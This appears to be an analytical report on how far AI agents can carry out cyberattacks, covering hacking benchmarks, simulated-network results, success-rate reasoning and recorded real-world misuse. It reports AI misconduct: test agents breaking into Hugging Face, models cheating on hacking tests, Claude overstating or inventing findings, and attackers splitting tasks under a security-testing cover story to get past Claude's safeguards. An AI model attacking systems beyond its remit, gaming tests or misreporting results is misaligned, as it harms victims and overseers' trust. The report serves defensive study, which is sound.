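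When the company published the plan, it was still developing a way for staff to halt tests company-wide, and it wanted its own models to search continuously for weaknesses in the isolation. Some research was slowly resuming under the new controls, while other work needed further upgrades. These measures would probably have made July's attack harder, but someone would still have had to decide to halt the tests.

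The legal consequences are less settled. Hutchins told Straight Arrow that hacking law depends on whether someone knowingly broke in, which is hard to show when a company's agents chose the target themselves.

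## How much of an attack agents can carry out without human help

The break-ins of summer 2026 showed that agents could get into real organisations, but not how often they succeed or how much of an attack they can finish. Researchers measure this by having agents solve single-skill puzzles, exploit known flaws, search for unknown ones, and attack simulated networks from start to finish. By December 2026 the best models could do all four without help, and two of them reliably broke into a carefully secured simulated company. Nobody has publicly shown that a model can do the same to a well-run organisation whose security team is trying to stop it.

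### Single skills

The simplest tests are puzzles. An agent gets a small program or website with a deliberate weakness and has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, as people do in "capture the flag" contests. AISI has 96 narrow tasks that test skills such as breaking codes and finding flaws in websites. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, compares open-weight and closed models on 70 of them. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per attempt. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. This held at every level of difficulty, from tasks for a data analyst with little security knowledge to tasks for someone with ten years' experience.

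Some tests of single skills are becoming too easy to show how much better the next model is. SRE-Bench measures whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved 88.0% of the tasks on its first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer, solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

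Puzzles also leave out much of what makes an attack hard. The agent knows that a solution exists, and it rarely has to find its way through a large network. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) says that puzzles are too simple and unrealistic for advanced AI, and that they poorly represent how defenders monitor their systems. AISI therefore began building its own simulated networks.

### Turning a known flaw into an attack

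*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, is closer to real work. It contains 898 flaws that had affected real software: 520 from open-source programs, 185 from a component of the Chrome browser and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. The agent gets a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it. Each model had one attempt of up to two hours per flaw.

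Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 flaws (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 succeeded with 54 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 12, and no other model exceeded 15. The software's standard defences were off in these runs. When Wang and colleagues turned them on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded with 45 flaws, GPT-5.5 with 21 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with none. These defences, which are already widely used, stopped most but not all of the attacks by the best models of spring 2026.

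Newer models do considerably better. noze reports scores of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 30.3% for Sol, 30.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and 22.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the companies may not have used the original time limit. Some of the tasks are impossible, so Astra is closer to the maximum possible score than 42.4% suggests. If their share lies between 22% (the 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved) and the developers' upper estimate of 40%, Astra solved 54–71% of the solvable tasks.

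ExploitBench similarly measures whether a model can build a complete exploit for a given flaw, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Astra scored 100% on it and Sol 78.5%, but on a version dated June to August 2026, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 11.5%. The first scores may be higher because the models had learned about older flaws from published descriptions during training. If so, the lower scores are a better guide to what an agent could do with a newly public flaw.

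### Finding flaws nobody knew about

Searches for zero-days are harder to score because nobody knows how many a program contains. Testers can count the flaws an agent found but can't tell what share it missed, so the public evidence is mostly examples.

ExploitGym tells agents which flaw to exploit, but they sometimes found and used a different one. Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden data in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it did not use the flaw it was given. GPT-5.5 retrieved the data in 210 tasks and did not use the given flaw in 90 of them. Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw nearby, but sometimes it decided that the original one was a dead end and looked elsewhere. Some of these other flaws may already have been public, since the test uses old versions of the software.

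Astra's discoveries are clearer evidence. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk scale. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The zero-days show that Astra can do this, but not how many searches it takes.

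In a similar exercise, AISI staff spent two weeks using several leading models to look for mistakes in the settings of a test copy of AISI's own research platform, and they found and fixed several real ones. People had built this system for ordinary work, not as a puzzle. But staff worked alongside the models, so the exercise is weaker evidence about what agents can do alone.

### Attacking a whole network

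A cyber range is a simulated network for practising and measuring attacks. To complete one, an agent has to plan, link many steps and recover when something fails, so ranges are the most direct test of how much of an attack an agent can carry out by itself.

AISI's test range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, the agent started with access to them, and AISI had deliberately left a route for it to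 find.

The institute's newest range, Zero Energy, is harder. It imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months working on it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what a customer could do with them.

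| Range | Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The Last Ones** | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not stated | Not stated |
| **Cooling Tower** | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | Not stated | Not stated |
| **Zero Energy** | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| **Zero Energy** | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| **Zero Energy** | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

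GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy. If its true success rate there were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. All 12 runs were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed on other networks.

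Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but they have also improved quickly. In AISI's July comparison, which allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 of The Last Ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

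### What has changed since February

The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks on their own. This was a fair assessment at the time, since no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones. Mythos Preview's first success two months later showed that such attacks were possible, though it was not reliable, succeeding in only 6 of 10 attempts. The Astra models then solved Zero Energy in all 23 completed runs, so the February finding is out of date for simulated networks without active defenders.

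According to the report, nobody had yet reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. The Hugging Face incident also made that statement out of date.

The finding still holds only for networks with people defending them. No public test shows an agent reliably completing a long attack while a security team tries to stop it. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't show this either, because it involved hundreds of agents and the company locked them out within days.

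In passages quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC similarly warns against treating the Zero Energy results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British organisations' networks, particularly those that fall short of its security standards. The February finding therefore doesn't show that poorly protected organisations are safe.

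### What the ranges leave out

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching them and responding. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network. AISI's earlier ranges lacked even the defensive software, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm.

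On a test range that nobody is monitoring, an agent can make a clumsy attempt, fail and try again. In a real company, the failed attempt might lead staff to reset passwords or disconnect a machine. Suppose an agent always completes a 30-step attack when nobody interferes. If each step has an independent 3% chance of alerting someone who then stops the attack, an agent with the same technical skill will finish only about 40% of the time.

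The NCSC thinks defenders could probably detect attacks like those on Zero Energy, but detection helps only if someone responds in time, and many small organisations have no one to respond at night. A range without defenders is more realistic for a firm with no security team, and Zero Energy's controls may well be better than that firm's own.

Real networks are also larger and messier. Zero Energy had no cloud systems or real users, so the agents had less to navigate but also fewer ways in. For example, they had no employees to deceive, and deception is one of the most common ways into a real organisation. Agents may also do better on software and layouts that resemble their training data than on an old system that a hospital has modified for years.

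AISI had set up part of the range incorrectly, so the agents could reach more internal systems at the start than it intended. They had no login details, but AISI treated their position as that of an attacker who already has a foothold. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence about the later stages of an intrusion than about getting in. AISI plans to separate the two by starting some future runs outside the network and others inside it.

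### Why a score can be too low or too high

Time limits can hide what a model is capable of. When Wang and colleagues repeated ExploitGym with six hours per task instead of two, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. A short limit can therefore make a stronger model look closer to a weaker one than it is. Thesis9 notes that even Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions. A real attacker could choose to allow a model more time and tokens than these tests did.

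An attacker can also use several models. Between them, the models succeeded with 239 flaws across all the ExploitGym experiments, including the longer runs, compared with 157 for the best single model in two hours. Specialised tools might raise the total further, since Wang and colleagues provided none. AISI likewise made no special effort to maximise the performance of the open-weight models it tested.

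Safer tests may now slightly understate what agents can do. AISI used to give some agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident in which agents acted against real people, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. It resumed most of its testing in autumn with tighter limits on access. The agents that attacked Zero Energy had no internet connection, so they couldn't look anything up. The change was worth making, but the newest results may not be fully comparable with older ones.

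Refusals lower scores too. ExploitGym's main experiments ran without the companies' classifiers, but the models' training still led them to refuse some tasks. GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 declined 23, all of which count as failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 often gave up early because they judged that a flaw was not exploitable. When the researchers turned OpenAI's usual filters back on for GPT-5.5 and gave it ordinary instructions, it made no progress towards an exploit, which is good evidence about the filters but not about the model's skill.

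A test that counts cheating as success can make a model seem more skilled than it is. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI ran five leading models 475 times each and found in July that all of them had tried to cheat in hacking tests. ExploitGym reduces this problem by having other models check whether an agent used the intended flaw. But which flaw the agent used matters less to a victim, because the agent has broken in either way.

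AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' technical skill, since more effort and better tools could only have helped. But the models might do worse against a real company of similar size, because its staff could stop them.

### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

In 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, defined a much more demanding standard, the "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent". Such an agent can start and sustain a hacking operation without human supervision, at the level of a sophisticated criminal gang or better. It must be able to attack well-defended networks for weeks or longer without losing access. It must also be able to find computers to run on, obtain money, coordinate its copies, avoid shutdown and adapt when defenders respond.

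The minimum level corresponds to about ten experienced hackers working for several months with a budget of up to $1 million. Ten people working full time for three months put in roughly 5,000 hours, about 250 times the hours AISI estimates for The Last Ones. Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones, but AISI can't say precisely how much harder.

| Criterion | Best public evidence | Do current systems meet it? |
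|---|---|---|
| **Completing a multi-stage attack alone** | The Astra models solved Zero Energy in all 23 completed runs | Yes, in simulation |
| **Beating well-defended networks** | Zero Energy had good controls but no active defenders | Partly |
| **Continuing for weeks or months** | Typical solves of Zero Energy took 15 to 43 hours | Not shown |
| **Avoiding detection and shutdown** | Zero Energy did not measure this, and Hugging Face expelled the July agents | Not shown |
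| **Coordinating many copies** | About 1,200 OpenAI agents shared a message board, on one company's systems | Partly |
| **Obtaining computers and money** | Small models copied themselves across a simplified test network | Not shown |
| **Adapting methods and tools** | The Astra models built and repaired tools during their runs | Partly |

On this evidence, no current system meets the full definition. The Astra models come closest on attack skills, and the largest gaps are in staying hidden and supporting themselves. A criminal could fill some of those gaps by renting servers, choosing targets and collecting the money. With a criminal's help, an agent can therefore be very dangerous long before it meets every criterion, but Amodei's lasting botnet would need to meet most of them.

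The think tank offered 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when such agents might become feasible. It extended earlier trends in which the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months in software and every eight in hacking. AISI has since reported a pace for hacking close to METR's estimate for software, a doubling every 4.2 months. Repeating the calculation from the beginning of 2026 at the faster rate gives a range of early 2027 to mid-2028, which would begin within the near term. But these trends come mostly from tests without defenders, so they may be a poor guide to how quickly agents will learn to hide from people or survive attempts to remove them.

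## What low success rates do and do not show

The best agents now succeed almost every time on simulated networks, but real attacks have succeeded less often. In the campaign that first drew wide attention to attacks by agents, the attackers failed against most of their targets. Attackers also use only a tiny share of the software flaws reported each year. Sceptics can reasonably take comfort from both facts, since an agent that usually fails and a flaw that nobody uses do little harm. How much comfort depends on how many attempts attackers can make and what happens when one succeeds.

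### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It traced the activity to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

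Human operators picked the targets and built a framework that split each intrusion into small tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless alone, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude studied the targets' systems, found flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It mostly used standard open-source tools. The operators approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to get further into its systems, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities.

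Anthropic "validated a handful of successful intrusions" but gave no exact number. If a handful means three to six, the success rate was 10–20% per target. The bans may have interrupted some of the other attacks before they had either succeeded or failed.

The estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work is harder to interpret, because Anthropic applied it to different things. In its full report, Anthropic wrote that Claude carried out 80–90% of "tactical" work, while people supplied 10–20% of "total effort". In a shorter post, it wrote that AI performed 80–90% of the campaign and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Anthropic inferred the figure from the pace, volume and pattern of requests but did not publish the calculation.

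Two worked examples in the full report show roughly how the work was divided. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. People therefore accounted for at most about 14% of the time in either example, not counting the time they had spent building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building the framework the hardest part of the system in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

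Claude also made the attackers' work harder. It "frequently overstated findings", according to the full report, and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic itself first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

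### What outsiders made of it

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. He added that the techniques were all standard and that defenders could already detect them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared such indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited the company for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often people had intervened, where the model had gone wrong, and which tasks ordinary tools could have done as well.

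Others doubted how autonomous the attacks were. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, saw "advanced automation" rather than true autonomy, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks themselves trivial but was alarmed that AI had largely coordinated them. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, questioned Anthropic's motives. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, he told an American senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" (rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain) were manipulating the senator.

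These criticisms weaken the 80–90% figure much more than they weaken the basic account. Even if Claude did only half of the work, one operator could have attacked more organisations than before. But the criticisms don't explain the low success rate. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggested that Claude's false reports might be responsible. Good defences could also explain it, as could cautious operators who declined to approve the next step. The cause matters for the coming year because a newer model might make fewer false reports but would not make operators less cautious.

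The September campaign's success rate is also old. Leading models scored near zero on Irregular's expert-level hacking tests until mid-2025 and reached 60% by late autumn, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. The article interprets the campaign as a state trying out autonomous capabilities piece by piece. If so, the group may have cared more about learning what worked than about getting into all 30 organisations.

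### Few flaws are ever exploited

The other reassuring figure is the share of published software flaws that attackers exploit, which has stayed at about 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws so far this year, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). The figure comes from VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use. Its count of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that this was more than double the total for all of 2025, and that VulnCheck credits AI-assisted research with most of the discoveries.

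If attackers keep using 1.4% of published flaws, an increase from 50,000 to 100,000 published flaws would raise the number they use from 700 to 1,400. Defenders would then have twice as many dangerous flaws to fix.

The actual rise since 2025 is somewhat smaller, because the share was higher that year. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counted 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025, about 1.8% of the 48,150 that another tracker, CVE.ICU, lists for that year. The 1,363 recorded by mid-November are about 1.5 times as many. At the same average pace, the total would reach about 1,570 by the end of December, or 1.8 times the 2025 figure.

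The figures looked more reassuring in the summer. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. Garrity, of VulnCheck, concluded that the impact of AI-assisted discovery had been "real but modest", but warned that evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a flaw becomes public. If the November count uses the same method, VulnCheck recorded nearly 870 more exploited flaws in the next four and a half months, more than twice the earlier monthly rate. Exploitation then seems to have grown roughly in step with publication, as a steady share implies.

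Neither count shows how much of the exploitation involved agents. Google's researchers thought attackers might be using AI to study patches and turn known flaws into working attacks, but they did not see a flood of new zero-days (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

The 1.4% is also not a success rate for attackers. Most of the other flaws have no known attacks against them, so they provide little evidence of how often attacks fail. One exploited flaw can also have many victims. In the August campaign against print-management software, agents used a few flaws to break into 395 organisations.

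Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery. That is 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general, so AI-found flaws don't appear to be especially dangerous. When researchers find them first, software makers have a chance to repair them before anyone attacks.

### Why cheap attempts matter

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that low success rates will not protect anyone for long. Because agents can tailor attacks cheaply, an operator can profit from the few attempts that work even if most fail. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build their own hacking agents in closed environments to learn which attacks to expect.

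The argument concerns a criminal who wants as much money as possible from many victims and doesn't care which ones pay. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into each target, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails against all of 30 targets is 0.99^30, or about 74%, which leaves about a 26% chance of at least one success. With 1,000 targets, at least one success is almost certain, and the attacker can expect about ten break-ins.

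A Just Security article describes how a state might use advanced agents to target a whole sector in parallel, such as energy companies or defence contractors. An attacker that could previously try only 30 companies might then try every company in the sector.

But the calculation assumes that failure has no consequences. Failed attempts can alert a victim, who may warn others, or the model's provider, which may close the account. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 2% chance of ending the campaign without success. Each attempt is then twice as likely to end the campaign as to succeed, so the campaign has only a one in three chance of succeeding before it is stopped, even with unlimited targets. More generally, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and ends the campaign with probability *q*, that chance is *p*/(*p* + *q*).

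| Number of targets | Chance of at least one success if nothing stops the campaign | Chance of success before a stop, at 2% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| **30** | 26% | 20% |
| **100** | 63% | 32% |
| **1,000** | Over 99.9% | 33% |

The risk of being stopped makes little difference to a small campaign but removes most of the advantage of a large one. After the first hundred or so targets, adding more hardly helps the attacker. AI companies therefore have good reason to monitor for attacks, even if they catch only a small share of individual attempts. In September 2025, Anthropic detected the campaign because the activity was sustained, after the attackers' cover story had worked for a time.

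Attackers can start again after a ban. If a group opens new accounts and runs five such campaigns, its chance of at least one success rises from 33% to 87%. It could also move to an open-weight model on its own computers, where no provider is watching. If that cut its risk of being stopped from 2% to 0.1% per attempt, it would succeed before that happened about 91% of the time. In both cases, the success rate per attempt would be just as low, but it would offer much less protection.

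False reports of success can also limit a campaign, because checking them takes time. If an agent attacks 1,000 targets, gets into ten and falsely reports success against 10% of the rest, its operator receives 109 claims, of which 99 are false. At two hours per claim, a person would need 218 hours to find the ten real break-ins. Zhuo and colleagues argue that hallucinations, a model's false statements, don't meaningfully constrain an attacker who can make attempts on a massive scale, but this underestimates how long checking takes.

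A program can sometimes do that checking, for example by testing whether a password works. Judging whether a stolen document is valuable or already public is harder to automate. Zhuo and colleagues' argument is therefore more convincing for thieves who need only a working login than for spies looking for particular secrets.

### Shared causes and unequal targets

Real attempts are rarely independent, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes and many organisations run the same software. If an agent fails because it misunderstands a common security product, it will probably fail wherever it meets that product, so trying another 900 companies that use it adds little to the chance of success.

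The same average success rate can produce very different outcomes. Suppose an agent's method has a 10% chance of working at all. If it works, the agent breaks into 10% of its targets, and if it doesn't, the agent breaks into none. The average success rate is still 1%, and an attacker with 1,000 targets still gets ten victims on average. But there is a 90% chance of no victims and a 10% chance of about 100.

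Shared causes therefore make an attacker's results less reliable and the worst results worse. They also mean a long series of failures can end abruptly. A new model may not make the mistake that stopped the old one everywhere, or somebody may publish a flaw in software that thousands of organisations use. A success rate measured before such a change would not predict it.

Targets also differ in value. A criminal may be satisfied with breaking into any ten small firms, but a spy who wants the plans of a particular aircraft needs access to an organisation that has them. Valuable organisations usually have better defences, so a success rate averaged over a mixed list of targets probably overstates an agent's chances against the most important ones.

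A low success rate can be more alarming than it looks, since one break-in at a widely used supplier can matter more than hundreds at small firms. In the 2025 campaign, the few confirmed victims included major technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. For an intelligence service, getting into even one government agency could make up for many failed attempts elsewhere.

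### What the rates leave out

Hardly anybody knows how many real attacks agents have attempted, and a success rate can't be calculated without that number. An organisation that blocks an agent may see only another automated probe among thousands, and it has little reason to report it. These missing failures make agents look more successful than they are. Successful intrusions can also go unnoticed, especially when spies try to stay hidden. This has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger.

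Anthropic could count the targets in its case because it had records of what the operators asked Claude to do, but it can see only the use of its own models. Murray noted that, without published indicators, other organisations could not tell whether the same campaign had reached them.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model when it could have built something in-house. She suspected the group wanted people to notice. If more careful attackers do use private models, the cases that AI companies disclose are unrepresentative, and their success rate may be quite different from the rate elsewhere.

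Even flaws, which have public records, are hard to count consistently. VulnCheck's figures for 2025 give an exploited share of about 1.8% if the count includes older flaws that attackers first used that year. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* counted only flaws published in 2025 and reported 422 out of more than 40,000, or 1%. Google's researchers, in a separate count, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, far fewer than VulnCheck had found in six. Both organisations report an increase, which is more informative than either total.

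The choice of denominator can matter even more. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with Claude. By the time of Garrity's half-year analysis, the programme had reported 23,019 findings, 126 of which had become published flaws. Attackers had used one of those 126, which is 0.8% of the published flaws but only 0.004% of the findings.

The same problem arises when people compare rates from different kinds of evidence. Suppose an attacker runs an agent 200 times against 50 organisations, trying four flaws. Eight runs succeed, against five organisations, all through the same flaw. The success rate is 4% per run, 10% per target and 25% per flaw. All three figures are correct, but comparing one attacker's rate per run with another's rate per target would be meaningless.

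| What the rate measures | Example | Result | What could change the rate without changing the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Break-ins per target** | The September 2025 campaign | "A handful" of about 30 | Attackers add easier or harder targets to the list |
| **Exploited flaws per published flaw** | VulnCheck, 2026 to mid-November | 1,363 for 100,222 | Researchers publish more minor flaws |
| **Exploited flaws per AI-found flaw** | VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | 14 of 1,061 | Researchers become better at recording AI's role |
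| **Unsanctioned break-ins per test run** | Anthropic's review of its hacking tests | 6 of 141,006 | Testers run more exercises with no internet connection |
| **Completed attacks per test run** | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Testers choose an easier or harder network |

The success rates in the table range from near zero to 100%, but they don't contradict each other, because each measures something different. None of them is the chance that an agent will break into a particular hospital next year, which also depends on how often attackers try, how good the hospital's defences are and whether anyone responds to an alarm. Counts of victims and losses are incomplete too, but they measure harm directly, and attackers' unrecorded failures don't distort them.

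## What misuse has been recorded outside the laboratory

In 2026 investigators, AI companies and governments described more than a dozen attacks in which people used AI against real organisations. The victims included ministries, manufacturers, an insurer and 13 town halls, and most of the known harm was data theft. The evidence that AI took part is strong in some cases and close to hearsay in others. Even where an agent left clear traces, it may have done only the less important part of the attack.

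### Grading the evidence

The cases below have one of three grades, depending on how anyone knows that AI was involved.

"Logged" means that somebody has read records of the instructions an agent received or the actions it took. The records may belong to the company that provides the model, as in the campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, or the attacker may have left them behind. "Inferred" means that investigators examined an attack and concluded that AI took part, often from signs such as the attack's speed. "Suspected" means that a victim or an official has said AI took part without publishing the reasons, or that observers think it likely.

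Much of the best evidence from 2026 is available because attackers were careless. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could study one attacker's tools and session logs because the attacker's agent had accidentally made its own working folder public. Such files can show how an attacker combined several companies' models, which no single provider can see. But they contain only what was on the server when researchers found it. They also come from careless attackers, who may use agents differently from careful ones.

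Investigators can know that AI was used in an attack without knowing who used it. According to analysts cited in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, so investigators can no longer rely on a group's usual tools to recognise it.

### What Google and Anthropic reported

Google and Anthropic both published threat reports in September 2026. Sabin reported that both companies have described attackers using swarms of agents. Model providers can supply the strongest evidence of such misuse because they can read what customers asked their models to do.

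A provider has weaker evidence about events outside its own service. Google can log an attacker's requests to its Gemini models, but it can't tell from a new exploit whether a person or a model wrote it, so AI's role in attacks on newly patched flaws is only suspected. A company's threat report can therefore mix all three grades, and readers have to check each claim separately.

Security companies have described similar campaigns. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker whose agents stole thousands of third parties' login details. The theft was fast, but the number of stolen login details is a poor measure of the damage until someone uses them.

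Trend Micro, a Japanese security company, found two campaigns against governments and financial organisations in Latin America in which attackers used AI agents from the first break-in through to the theft of data. The two groups seemed to be independent but used very similar methods, which the company took as a sign of a broader trend. The methods may also be alike because similar AI models lead to similar methods. If so, investigators may have more trouble telling AI-using groups apart, though their attacks may be easier to anticipate.

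### Thailand's finance ministry

In July 2026 the security company Hunt.io found a Hong Kong server where an attacker had left folders open to anyone. Hunt.io and Diachenko (2026), in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, report recovering 585 files from it, including stolen login details, malware and programs written for particular machines inside Thailand's finance ministry. The activity had begun by mid to late June and was still going on.

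The attacker was using Hermes, an open-source agent, with a setting that let it run commands without a person's approval. Five of the files were logs of its work. They show the agent looking for ways to gain more control of a ministry machine, listing files and services, and searching a folder the attacker had told it to catalogue, which held staff assessments and personnel records going back to 2012.

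The logs leave little doubt that an agent worked inside the ministry's network, but they are weaker support for the investigators' statement that Hermes "largely" drove the attack. All five concern exploration after somebody had already broken in, and Hunt.io and Diachenko could not establish how the break-in happened. As they describe the logs, none shows the agent breaking in, writing the malware or choosing the ministry as a target. A person prepared at least some of the attack and gave the agent some of its tools.

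The attacker had compromised several systems, but the investigators found no sign that data had left the network. According to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*, the activity seemed to be preparation for later operations. Various signs suggested that the operators spoke Chinese, but Hunt.io did not link them to a known group. The ministry had not acknowledged the intrusion and did not respond to The Record's request for comment.

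In June, Hunt.io had found another campaign that reached a Thai government system. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to work out how to get past defences, adapt exploits and create phishing pages, which trick people into giving up their passwords. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that they stole Thai employees' data and broke into an Afghan government system for citizens' complaints. AI seems to have assisted these attackers more than it acted independently, yet they took more data than anyone is known to have taken in the more autonomous attack on the finance ministry.

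### Companies, town halls and emergency services

On 25 September a hacker directed agents at more than 1,200 websites. Over the next few weeks the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance maker SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the hacker didn't need to do anything more after starting them. Researchers told Reuters that the hacker had spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek models and Claude Code. The grade is probably "logged", because researchers who know which models the hacker used and how much was spent have most likely seen some of the hacker's records.

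The agents succeeded against roughly 8% of the sites, probably a lower rate than in the campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025. But they attacked about 40 times as many targets, so they breached about 100 companies, compared with a handful in that campaign. The AI cost about $4 per site and $50 per company breached, not counting servers, software and the hacker's time. A "breach" can mean anything from access to an unimportant web server to the theft of a customer database, so the damage may have varied a great deal between companies.

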